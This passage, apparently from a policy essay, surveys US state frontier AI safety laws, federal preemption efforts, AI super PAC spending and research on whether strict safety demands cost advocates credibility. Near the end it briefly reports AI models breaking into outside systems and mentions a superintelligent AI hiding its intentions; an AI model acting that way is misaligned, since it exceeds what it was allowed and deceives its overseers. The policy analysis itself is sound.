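| Highest civil penalty | 10% of compute cost, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

For the smallest company with the main duties, a $3 million penalty is 0.6 per cent of a year's revenue.

### Who came round

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, arguing that frontier safety was a matter for the federal government, but it later supported SB 315. It still preferred a federal law, but its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told an Illinois Senate committee in April 2026 that the three states could "help create a de facto national direction of travel". Anthropic had asked for changes to SB 1047 and then given it lukewarm approval. It later endorsed SB 53 and sent representatives to the signing of SB 315.

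The Illinois bill passed 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. The remaining industry opposition was about the audits. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, complained that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards to guide them.

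This is a good objection, and Bullock shares part of it. The companies will choose and pay their own auditors, so he expects auditors to compete to cause them the least trouble. He proposes a federal agency that could license auditors and set minimum standards, which would mean more regulation than Illinois has.

The laws' mildness doesn't explain all of the change. The Illinois votes came in May 2026, weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company held it back from the public. Bullock credits that announcement with a "remarkable shift" in the whole debate. SB 53 is better evidence of the effect of milder terms because it passed before Mythos, but its support was narrower. Some technology trade groups lobbied against it, and Sacks attacked Anthropic over state legislation within weeks of Newsom signing the bill.

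### A bill the White House called unfixable

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah who used to work at Google, proposed HB 286, a bill much like SB 53. It used the same 10²⁶ threshold and placed the heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year. They would have had to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days. Unlike SB 53, the bill would also have required these developers to have a child protection plan for any chatbot that had 1 million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably reach.

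A House committee approved it without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill then died in the Senate. In June Fiefia beat an incumbent from his own party in a Senate primary, by 69.5 per cent to 30.5, and he plans to bring the bill back.

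Someone who thinks a bill goes too far can normally name a change that would make it acceptable, such as a higher threshold or the removal of the chatbot clause. The letter's quoted words, including "unfixable", leave no room for such a change. They fit an objection to any state law on the subject, however mild.

### Attempts to override the states

Accelerationists have responded to these bills mainly by calling for preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and put essentially nothing in their place. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium.

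Republicans tried again that November to preempt state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but failed to get preemption into the annual defence bill. On 11 December, Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws were "onerous". But a president cannot repeal a state law by order, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

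Three months later Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft would require large developers to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. That is stricter than any of the three state laws. In return, the draft would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years.

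This time much of the resistance came from people who wanted more regulation. Unions and consumer advocates objected, and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter against the freeze. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed but thought it would do more harm than good as written. He would happily trade the three state laws for a federal equivalent, but the draft would override any state law "specifically regulating" development. He expected courts to apply that phrase to laws that companies could obey only by changing how they train their models, which might include some laws protecting children from chatbots.

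The sponsors later split the draft into separate bills. Their safety bill, the FRONTIER Act of 23 July, would stop states from adding duties, but only in three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, and on 19 November Trahan proposed to change this ban to "floor preemption". Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that this would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one.

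A floor would set a minimum for every state but would not give companies a single set of rules, so people who sincerely want uniformity have a reason to oppose it. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte had not agreed to the change by 1 December, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Congress had still not passed a law overriding any state's frontier safety rules.

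### Leading the Future

Supporters of preemption also tried to change who sat in Congress. Leading the Future, the super PAC network that Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans fund, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It advocates light regulation and one national rulebook. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how the network uses the cryptocurrency industry's 2024 strategy of raising an enormous sum, spending it against a few candidates who favour regulation, and supporting friendly ones in both parties.

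Its main target was Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act as a member of the New York State Assembly and was running for Congress in Manhattan. The network spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary of June 2026. Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards, spent about $15 million to help him. Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit on condition that it did not spend the money on elections.

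Bores came second. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Leading the Future had defeated an author of AI regulation without replacing him with an opponent of it. Such a defeat might still frighten other legislators, which was presumably the group's aim.

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Greg Brockman backed out of a further $25 million donation after OpenAI employees protested, and that the network's only named Democratic donor, Ron Conway, said he would not give again. In the autumn the network put most of its money into safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, through two linked super PACs, to support the Republican Darline Graham, who lost South Carolina's Senate election.

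Of the 48 congressional candidates that Leading the Future supported, 41 won (85 per cent), with two races still undecided when NDTV Profit published its count. Of the 17 that Public First supported, 10 won (59 per cent), including Wiener. These win rates are weak evidence of influence, because a candidate in a safe seat would have won anyway. Estimates of total spending vary with what people count, but NDTV Profit puts it at $54 million or more for Leading the Future and, by Public First's own figures, over $63 million for the other side.

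The election results also did not measure support for laws like SB 53. Two-thirds of voters told the NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good, but many were angry about data centres, and Democrats did well nearly everywhere. Even some of the candidates Leading the Future supported did not follow its position. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then came out in favour of state AI regulation.

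### Salib's puzzle

Peter Salib, a law professor, is sceptical of AI regulation in general but not of rules against catastrophe. Salib (2025) wrote *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* in June 2025, while Congress was considering the ten-year moratorium. He was puzzled that writers he admired agreed that AI might soon cause mass deaths and that this called for targeted laws, yet opposed each targeted law proposed. He named Kevin Frazier, who had opposed the RAISE Act, and Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein, who had criticised SB 1047 and called for federal preemption.

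Frazier thought that RAISE's fines were too small for large companies and too large for small ones, that New York's attorney general lacked the staff to enforce the law well, that words such as "unreasonable" were vague, and that there might not be enough auditors. Salib says these criticisms apply to practically any law, not that they are false. All regulators have limited budgets, and every fine hurts a small firm more than a big one. A critic who relies on such objections has to show that a better law is possible and likely to pass.

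His argument can be put as a sum. Let *v* be the value of the bill on offer, *V* the value of a better one, and *q* the chance that rejecting the first leads to the second. Rejection makes sense only if

*q* × *V* > *v*.

If the better law would be 50% better, *q* has to be more than two-thirds. Even this is too generous to the critics because, as Salib points out, New York can pass its law now and Congress can still override it later.

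Events have mostly supported him. He predicted that other states would copy a well-written law instead of inventing incompatible ones, and Illinois did. He was too pessimistic about Congress, where a serious bill appeared within a year. But that bill copied some provisions almost word for word from SB 53, so the state laws seem to have helped the federal effort that critics of those laws said they were waiting for.

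### Four answers to Salib

The critics most often answer that fifty states may write a patchwork of fifty different laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. But only two states passed frontier safety laws that year, and the two laws are nearly the same. In a December 2026 debate, the group's president, Matt Schruers, gave a real example of conflict between state laws. Some online safety laws make companies verify users' ages, while others restrict the data they would need to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The three frontier laws have no such conflict. A company can comply with all three by meeting the shortest deadline and hiring an auditor every year.

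Ng gives another answer, that governments should regulate how models are used rather than the models themselves. This argument was stronger against SB 1047, which held developers responsible for what their models enabled, than it is against a duty to publish a plan. Regulating uses also doesn't address the theft of a model's weights or accidents inside the laboratory, because both can happen before there is a use to regulate.

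The objection about compliance costs is weak here. Schruers warned that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most, which is true of many AI laws, but the $500 million revenue threshold exempts small businesses from the main duties. The threshold also weakens the regulatory-capture argument, since those duties apply to Anthropic and not to the start-ups it is accused of trying to crush.

The fear that mild laws will become strict ones has much better support. Bullock writes that the three state laws "were always meant to lay the foundation for future efforts". Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a group that helped shape SB 315, called the bill a huge step forward and said the next step was outside judgement on whether a model is ready for release. Within ten months of SB 53, Illinois had added audits that California had left out. Trahan's revised bill would add duties for companies that use AI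 systems to build new ones.

Anyone who opposes SB 53 for this reason is predicting correctly, but legislatures have also loosened AI laws. New York weakened the RAISE Act before it took effect. In May 2026, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, the state replaced it with a milder one. Illinois went further than California by an open vote, not through a regulator gradually expanding its powers. If the objection to a mild law is that a later legislature might pass a strict one, safety advocates cannot meet it by being more moderate.

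### Whose conduct fits the objection

OpenAI opposed a bill that imposed a duty of care and supported one that did not. Ball similarly criticised SB 1047 but later praised the drafters of SB 53 for their restraint, so he is a poor example of Salib's puzzle, at least after August 2025.

Newsom's stated reason for vetoing SB 1047 was that it picked out models by size and cost. He nevertheless signed SB 53, which picks them out by training compute and bases its main duties on the developer's revenue, so it would also miss a small but dangerous model. SB 53's milder duties explain his change of mind better than his veto message does.

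Obernolte said that he wanted one national standard. An observer could fairly have doubted him in 2025, when he supported the moratorium, which contained no standard. A year later he sponsored a bill with audits and heavy fines, which fits what he had said. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that developers needed "clear rules of the road".

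The White House's conduct doesn't fit the complaint that AI safety proposals are too extreme. In February it rejected a Utah bill that would have let companies release whatever they liked. On 12 June it used export controls to forbid Anthropic to give foreigners access to Fable 5, one of its strongest models, which in practice meant withdrawing the model from the public. Bullock calls this a de facto licensing regime, and it was harsher than anything in SB 53. Mythos had alarmed officials between February and June, so they may have changed their minds about the danger. But they still opposed state laws, and the administration's objection seems to be mainly about who gets to restrict AI.

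Leading the Future's position is harder to judge. By the June primary, the law Bores had helped write was about as mild as California's, yet the network still spent $8.1 million against him. That spending is consistent with opposing state laws of any strength. It is less clear whether the network also opposes federal laws, because its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, says anybody serious about regulation and "frontier lab safety" should build a coalition that can get 60 votes in the Senate. The FRONTIER Act would test its position and that of the CCIA, whose president says preemption for its own sake is not the goal. A group that wants one national rule could consistently support Obernolte's version and oppose Trahan's, but a group that opposed both would have to explain what rule it would accept.

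## Whether strict demands cost safety advocates credibility with policymakers

Even modest proposals won't win over people who oppose every AI law. But many lawmakers have no fixed view, and some people who share safety advocates' fear of catastrophe think strict demands are driving those lawmakers away. They worry that a congressional aide who hears a proposal to shut down every large cluster of chips will stop listening before anyone mentions a milder proposal such as incident reporting.

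### How a demand could backfire

False alarms are one way to lose trust. Suppose an advocate calls for a limit on some model, a company releases it anyway, and nothing bad happens. Let *a* be the chance that a good judge of danger would have raised that alarm, and *b* the chance that a poor judge would. A lawmaker should then update as follows:

odds that the advocate is a good judge = earlier odds × *a* / *b*.

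If the lawmaker starts with even odds, and *a* is 20 per cent and *b* is 80 per cent, one false alarm lowers the probability that the advocate is a good judge from 50 per cent to 20 per cent. A second lowers it to about 6 per cent. This calculation applies to Ladish's forecast about Llama 2 if that forecast was wrong. It shouldn't apply to Thomas Larsen, who wanted to license such models but said they were probably harmless, though a busy lawmaker may remember only that he wanted to license them.

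Moderate groups can also lose credibility because of their allies' views, especially when they share donors and conferences. Opponents look for such connections. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, From the New World's *Need to Know* linked the Center for AI Safety, which co-sponsored the bill, to three donors, including Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur convicted of fraud. But that attack was about the group's funding, so a milder bill would have been just as open to it.

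A demand can also provoke the people it threatens into organising against it, even if the demand is justified.

Advocates can get only so much of policymakers' attention and ask for only so many favours. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy estimated that the average congressional aide has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. One meeting about a treaty that Congress won't consider could use up all of that time.

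### Did opposition to open models create an enemy?

Richard Ngo, then an AI governance researcher at OpenAI, argued in a 2024 online discussion that safety advocates' hostility to open-source AI had done a lot to turn e/acc from scattered anonymous Twitter accounts into a political force. He thought it was perhaps the biggest single cause. He argued that a movement forms much more easily when it has an enemy, and pointed out that Silicon Valley had quarrelled with the Democrats for a decade without organising against them until recently.

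As examples, he said that accelerationists had adapted an old flag with the slogan "come and take it" to refer to their GPUs, and that he had met principled libertarians, too mature for internet memes, who had moved towards e/acc because they shared its opposition to SB 1047. The flag is better evidence of anger at proposals to control hardware than of anger at proposals about open models.

When another participant asked for more evidence, Ngo replied that no legible evidence came to mind and that he was relying on impressions from knowing people in both camps. He may well know them better than most, but people explaining their politics to a safety researcher are likely to mention the reasons that concern safety researchers, and might not mention their other reasons.

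The main reply to Ngo was that organised opposition was coming anyway, because people who want AI as fast as possible have a motive to fight any regulation, and somebody would eventually have proposed some. Ngo thought this explained why they disagreed with safety advocates but not why they became organised. He suggested that without safety advocates as a convenient enemy, they might have put their enthusiasm for technology into some other cause.

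His advice doesn't depend on settling the history. He thinks advocates should accept proposals that would be useless in perhaps 20 per cent of the scenarios they fear, because trying to cover those too provokes disproportionate resistance. On this view, someone who thinks a large laboratory or a government is the likeliest source of catastrophe should ignore open models. This is hard advice for anyone who expects extinction by default, but a law that works in four-fifths of cases is still better than a complete one that never passes.

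Ngo also predicted that governments, the public and even the laboratories would want regulation within a few years, unless the proposals became toxic first. By May 2026, the Illinois House had voted for safety audits with no votes against, so the proposals of 2023 had not made regulation toxic there, whatever other damage they may have done.

### Alliance for the Future

One way to test Ngo's claim is to look at Alliance for the Future, a lobby group that opened in Washington in early 2024 with Brian Chau as its director. Its *About Us* page lists Guillaume Verdon, one of e/acc's founders, as a board member and Perry Metzger, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, as chairman. If Ngo was right, the group's founders should have been reacting to safety proposals, especially ones about open models.

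Alliance for the Future said in its manifesto that its members had "banded together to oppose the escalating panic around AI". It accused well-funded activists of seeking "dystopian measures" and devoted a section of the manifesto to open source. Chau told an interviewer that he would strongly oppose anything that prevented the publication of open-weight models.

But the founders had other complaints. They blamed decades of economic stagnation for America's worst problems, and they opposed licensing because they thought it would let established companies shut out competitors. They treated AI as a free-speech issue and thought government policy had pushed Google into giving its models a political slant. Their manifesto ends by asking for donations, which gave them a reason to make the enemy sound frightening, so it can't show that they would have stayed out of politics without an enemy.

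Chau is also an imperfect example of e/acc becoming a political force. He kept some distance from the movement because it takes positions on the meaning of life, and he considered himself a practical person. He said he would support, or at least not oppose, a law that punished bad actors and did negligible harm to ordinary users. If he meant it, he might have resisted narrower proposals less.

Well-funded opponents needed less provocation, because their companies stood to lose money from regulation whoever proposed it. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, a forum thread with extracts from a 2024 Politico article, describes a campaign led by IBM and Meta, with help from Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. The super PAC Leading the Future launched weeks after the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws. Its model, the cryptocurrency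 super PAC Fairshake, had spent $10 million against Katie Porter's Senate campaign, according to Fortune (2025).

Ngo's argument may be more convincing for Meta than for e/acc. One commenter in the thread, citing a remark by Andreessen, suggested that Meta published its models to stop a rival from monopolising the technology. If so, Meta might have had little objection to a heavy tax on frontier development, but proposals against open weights gave it a strong reason to oppose safety advocates. This is also speculation, but Meta's incentive is easier to see than the effect of a rallying symbol on e/acc.

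### Alexander's rule for choosing fights

More than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta, had just signed a letter supporting open models when Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and worries about superintelligence, wrote *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He thinks that fighting this coalition now would use up all of safety advocates' political capital and fail anyway.

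He bases this on a theory of how governments respond to danger. Politicians hate paying to prepare for a disaster, he writes, but they react strongly, often too strongly, once one has begun. He concludes that advocates should demand action in advance only when the first sign of trouble would come too late, as with a superintelligent AI that would hide its intentions until it was ready to act. When the danger is criminals using open models for hacking, he thinks advocates should state their forecast honestly and wait, because governments would restrict the models after the first expensive attacks.

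Alexander is advising people on where to make strict demands, not telling them to stop. By his rule, MIRI is right to ask for early action against superintelligence, but spending the same effort on a ban on today's open models would be a mistake.

The weak point is that a ban passed after the first disaster could not recall the models already published. Alexander expects the best closed models to remain about six months ahead, which would give defenders time to prepare. That might be enough for hacking, but it is much less reassuring for a biological weapon, since he concedes that there may be no small attack first.

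He also treats political capital as something that advocates use up. *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, a former employee's account of the Center for AI Policy's closure, suggests that it can grow. Representative Bill Foster attended an event where students demonstrated AI risks and later went to other groups' events. The author thinks advocates for the same cause mostly create opportunities for each other. But Foster is only one congressman and, as a physicist, may already have been interested.

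### Persuading people of the wrong thing

Ben Landau-Taylor, who studies industrial economics, thinks safety advocates have been too persuasive. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025), he argues that they convinced people AI would be enormously powerful, and that these people then set out to build it. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, donated to Yudkowsky's institute and met DeepMind's founder at one of the institute's events. Yudkowsky's arguments also inspired OpenAI's founders, and in 2017 Open Philanthropy, the main funder of effective altruist projects, gave OpenAI $30 million.

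Landau-Taylor says he anticipated this. In 2013 he asked two leaders of the movement whether their warnings might encourage the research they feared, and both thought it entirely plausible. He expects governments to make the same mistake as the entrepreneurs. He predicts that the US government will fund military AI research if advocates persuade it that AI will decide the future.

The charge that safety advocates inspired people to found AI companies is hard to reconcile with the charge that they lack credibility, since people who thought the advocates were cranks would be unlikely to found companies on their ideas. However, an audience can believe a warning about how powerful AI will be and ignore the call to stop. In that case, a milder request wouldn't help, because the description of the danger causes the problem.

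Landau-Taylor also doubts that delay is useful. He says American institutions are getting worse, so if AI arrives later, the government may be less competent. He complains that supporters of delay can't explain how going slower would produce better decisions. They can answer that researchers would get more time to work on alignment. That work depends more on laboratories and universities than on the quality of the government, but his point is a good one against people who expect politicians to use the time wisely.

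His best evidence concerns the founding of the laboratories, and it is little help in predicting what would happen if advocates asked Congress for less. He considers Yudkowsky's plan absurdly impractical, but he also thinks it is the only one that would help if its premises were true. He believes ordinary regulation would just move the research from companies to the government.

### The case for asking for what you want

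Supporters of strict demands reply that advocates who think a halt is necessary should say so. If they ask only for audits, an opponent will eventually find their real views on a forum and accuse them of hiding their aims. Accelerationists already suspect that mild laws are a first step towards strict ones, and being open about wanting a halt at least avoids the charge of deceit.

PauseAI's reason is more practical. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* argues that a movement needs one clear demand because it cannot rally people "behind a carefully hedged portfolio of policy options". PauseAI treats the pause as a means of preventing catastrophe and says it would support a better one if somebody found it. It also hopes to build a constituency that could make a strong policy possible later.

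Others want to shift the Overton window, the range of policies that respectable people will discuss. Proposing a treaty may make a proposal for audits seem ordinary. When this benefits a movement's moderate groups, sociologists call it a positive radical flank effect. The same demand can also have a negative effect by making the whole movement look unreasonable. Nobody can predict by reasoning alone which effect will be larger.

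### What research on other movements has found

In *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984), the sociologist Herbert Haines found that outside donations to moderate American civil rights organisations rose as radical activity increased between 1957 and 1970. That fits a positive flank effect, in which radicals increase support for moderates. But the whole movement was also becoming more prominent in those years, which could have increased donations by itself.

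*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. In each experiment, every participant read the same description of a moderate group, but the description of a second group varied. People supported the moderates more when the second group was radical, because the moderates seemed less extreme by comparison.

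This effect came from the radical group's tactics, such as destroying property, and not from its agenda. PauseAI and MIRI have extreme agendas but mostly conventional tactics, so if the finding carries over, their demands alone would do little to help moderate safety groups.

For *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024), Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway for a week in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from 50.3 per cent to 52.9 per cent. It tended to rise among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. The study had no comparison group that missed the protests, so something else in the news could explain part of the change.

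Radical groups can still hurt themselves. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reported six experiments in which people gave less support to movements that used more extreme protests. Violent groups may also hurt moderates. *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?* (Chenoweth and Schock, 2015) examined 106 mostly peaceful campaigns against governments between 1900 and 2006. Armed groups fighting alongside a campaign did not help it on average, and fewer people took part when such groups were active.

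None of this research is about AI, and nearly all of it measures the public's reaction to tactics. A more relevant study is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* by Hoes and Gilardi (2025). They tested the complaint, common among critics like Timnit Gebru, that talk of extinction makes people forget about bias and other present harms. In three experiments, 10,800 participants read headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or the benefits of AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them more.

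Hoes and Gilardi's study suggests that extinction warnings don't make people less concerned about other problems, at least among people who have just read a headline. But Hoes and Gilardi did not measure whether the warnings made participants trust safety advocates less, and they tested headlines about a danger rather than demands such as shutting down data centres.

Evidence about legislators is thinner. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislators. Their *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023) found that stories about AI engaged the legislators about as well as expert information did. Engagement meant opening an email and clicking on a link, which doesn't show whether legislators found the sender credible.

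A better test would be simple to design. Researchers could show congressional aides the same proposal for audits and tell a random half of them that its sponsor also wants a worldwide halt. If the aides who knew about the halt liked the audits less, the demand would be reducing the sponsor's credibility. To test for a flank effect, they would attribute the demand to a different organisation. No one seems to have run either experiment.

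### 406 meetings in Congress

In a 2025 appeal for donations, Green-Lowe reported that the Center for AI Policy had held 406 meetings with congressional offices in under two years. According to Green-Lowe, talking to aides about a ban or pause on superintelligence research tended to produce "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting", while proposing mandatory audits drew respectful interest, invitations to return and requests for comments on draft bills.

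This is the best available evidence for the credibility complaint, but it has limits. Green-Lowe doesn't say how many meetings included talk of a ban, or whether the aides who heard about one differed from the others. He also needed to persuade donors that his approach worked. He says the Center met most of the people responsible for AI policy in Congress about once a quarter. But 406 meetings in two years is only about 50 a quarter, and Congress has 535 voting members, so he must mean a much smaller group of important offices.

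The audits that aides took seriously were a strict demand, since the Center's 2025 bill required them for a permit to release a model. So if Green-Lowe's account is right, aides could take a strict limit seriously as long as it wasn't a halt. Familiarity may be part of the reason, since audits are a normal part of business and Congress has no experience of banning a field of research.

Three congressional offices accepted the Center for AI Policy's suggested changes to their bills, but none of those bills passed. Much milder bills also failed. The Center's last newsletter listed eight bipartisan bills it had endorsed without success, including one to develop standards for outside assessments of AI systems and another to protect whistleblowers. Green-Lowe blames wars, leadership struggles and the presidential election for Congress's inactivity. If Congress wasn't passing even these bills,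 the failure of a strict one is weak evidence that it was too strict.

Lawmakers gave mixed reasons for losing interest in 2024. Representative Ted Lieu had once said that frontier models "freaked" him out, but according to *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, he now wanted to know exactly what threat a law was supposed to stop. He was objecting to vagueness, and a narrower demand would not have met that objection without a clearer account of the danger.

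Jay Obernolte objected more directly to the strictness of the proposals. He called licences for frontier AI "the wrong path" and said his colleagues no longer expected an army of evil robots. But he had spent months talking to IBM and its allies, so it is hard to tell whether his opposition came from the advocates' demands or from lobbying. Two years later he was sponsoring a bill with mandatory audits and heavy fines, so if strict demands had lowered his opinion of the cause, the effect didn't last.

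### Why the Center closed

The Center ran out of money in 2025 after donors who worry about AI declined to fund it, so its shortfall doesn't show that strict demands cost it credibility with politicians. According to *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, some donors feared that advocacy could backfire by making AI safety a partisan issue or by locking in a bad law. Others worried that a clumsy group would take up time that aides might have given to a better one.

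These donors evidently believed some version of the credibility argument, though their belief isn't independent evidence for it. The former employee reports that less than 3 per cent of AI safety funding goes to advocacy. The former employee also writes that "we don't really know" whether the Center achieved anything, but that nobody consulted for the account thought it had done more harm than good. Critics would be less likely, however, to say so to a friendly former colleague.

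The closure therefore can't settle the question, because an organisation with a modest programme might also have struggled to raise money after the same hiring mistakes and the early departure of two founding members.

### ControlAI among British parliamentarians

ControlAI, a London campaign group, has been much blunter about the danger and seems to have done better. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Miotti, 2026) says that the group briefed more than 200 parliamentarians in little more than a year "without mincing words" about the stakes. It also credits the group's work with two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament.

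*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (2026) counts 125 supporters by 5 May 2026, 93 of them at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. ControlAI recruited them almost entirely by approaching strangers. About 6 per cent of the roughly 1,450 members of the two Westminster houses had signed, which is a lot for a small organisation but far too few to pass a bill.

Supporters who signed ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* agree that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security" and ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. They don't ask for a ban, so a member of parliament could sign the statement and still oppose everything in MIRI's treaty.

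The British campaign describes the danger in alarming terms but makes a fairly ordinary request. This suggests that politicians can tolerate hearing about extinction, and that Green-Lowe got blank stares because of the policy. It also fits his experience that binding rules get a better reception than a halt, although Westminster and Congress differ in many other ways.

In Canada, a multi-party group of MPs and senators signed a ControlAI statement calling for an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence, according to AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*. The campaign shows that some politicians will support a strict demand, though a prohibition on something nobody has built may be easier to support than a limit on models that voters use at work.

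PauseAI is known for demanding a worldwide pause in AI development, yet its British branch, PauseAI UK, reports that 63 British politicians signed an open letter it wrote. The letter made a much milder complaint, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking a safety promise. The politicians were evidently willing to join the group in making it, which is the opposite of what we would expect if strict demands badly damaged a group's credibility.

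Most of these figures come from the campaigners, who count signatures but not the people they put off. Politicians also risk very little by signing a statement. But interest had not faded by July 2026, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* that London politicians increasingly thought it should be. Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the Lords, was leading the campaign through ControlAI.

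### The laboratories ask for a slower pace

By the autumn of 2026, some of the best-known people asking for restraint were running AI companies. On 12 September, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing that outside evaluators work inside the laboratories, that companies coordinate their pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

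According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, while pointing out that Meta had delayed one of its own models for safety reasons.

Trump refused. Axios reported that by 14 September he had said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The Associated Press quoted him on 29 September as vowing never to "stifle" AI. Yet on the same day he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

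Trump's refusal to slow down is hard to blame on safety advocates with extreme demands. The people who asked him to slow down ran companies he wanted to see succeed, and they asked for far less than PauseAI's treaty. He also signed an accord that included auditors. Though it was voluntary, he would have had little reason to sign it if, as an accelerationist could argue, years of exaggerated warnings had hardened him against any warning.

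### What changed opinion

Advocates had been making strict demands since the spring of 2023, and for most of that time Washington moved away from them, so the demands alone can't explain why officials changed direction in 2026. They may have helped prepare for the change, as Green-Lowe hoped when he wrote that Congress should have a plan ready for when it decided to act. He thought advocates had wasted their first opportunity in 2023 because they had no concrete policy or network of contacts.

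The White House's attitude shifted after Anthropic revealed how good Mythos was at hacking, and before the July attack on Hugging Face. According to press reports quoted by Encode, a youth-led advocacy group, officials were considering an executive order that would require government testing and approval before companies released their models. Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, compared the process to approving "an FDA drug". Two years earlier, critics of the Center for AI Policy had called its proposal for release permits authoritarian.

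Hassett belonged to an administration hostile to state safety laws, and his comparison was prompted by a capability that officials could understand. Lieu had asked for a specific threat in 2024, and Mythos provided one. It is less clear how much the model itself influenced officials and how much Anthropic's decision to hold it back did, since a company that declines to sell its best product is more convincing than an advocate calling for such restraint.

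The summer's incidents probably did more to change the laboratories' own tone. Both companies' models had broken into outside systems, and Amodei's essay came within weeks of the detailed reports on the Hugging Face attack. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI had also paused training of its latest models by 25 September. Regulatory capture could explain why a large company would ask for rules that burden its rivals, but it less easily explains why the company would pause its own training.

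Public unease began earlier and came largely from sources other than safety advocates. In March 2026 a conservative coalition that included the Heritage Foundation announced a campaign for tougher AI rules, with a budget of at least $10 million. Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026) reports that the coalition said in its launch video that 83 per cent of Americans were worried about where AI was headed, and that it planned advertisements featuring parents, creators and workers. By July some Democrats were running for office on AI safety platforms while others pursued moratoriums on data centres, according to Axios' *Obama-Biden alumni launch AI policy initiative* (2026).

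Safety advocates can fairly claim some influence over how the laboratories' leaders think. Amodei and Altman had taken the risk of extinction seriously for years before the incidents, partly because of arguments by Yudkowsky and others. Landau-Taylor would point out that both men built the models anyway. He could also find some support in the accord, which shows that Washington has accepted the idea of superintelligence but does not intend to stop it.
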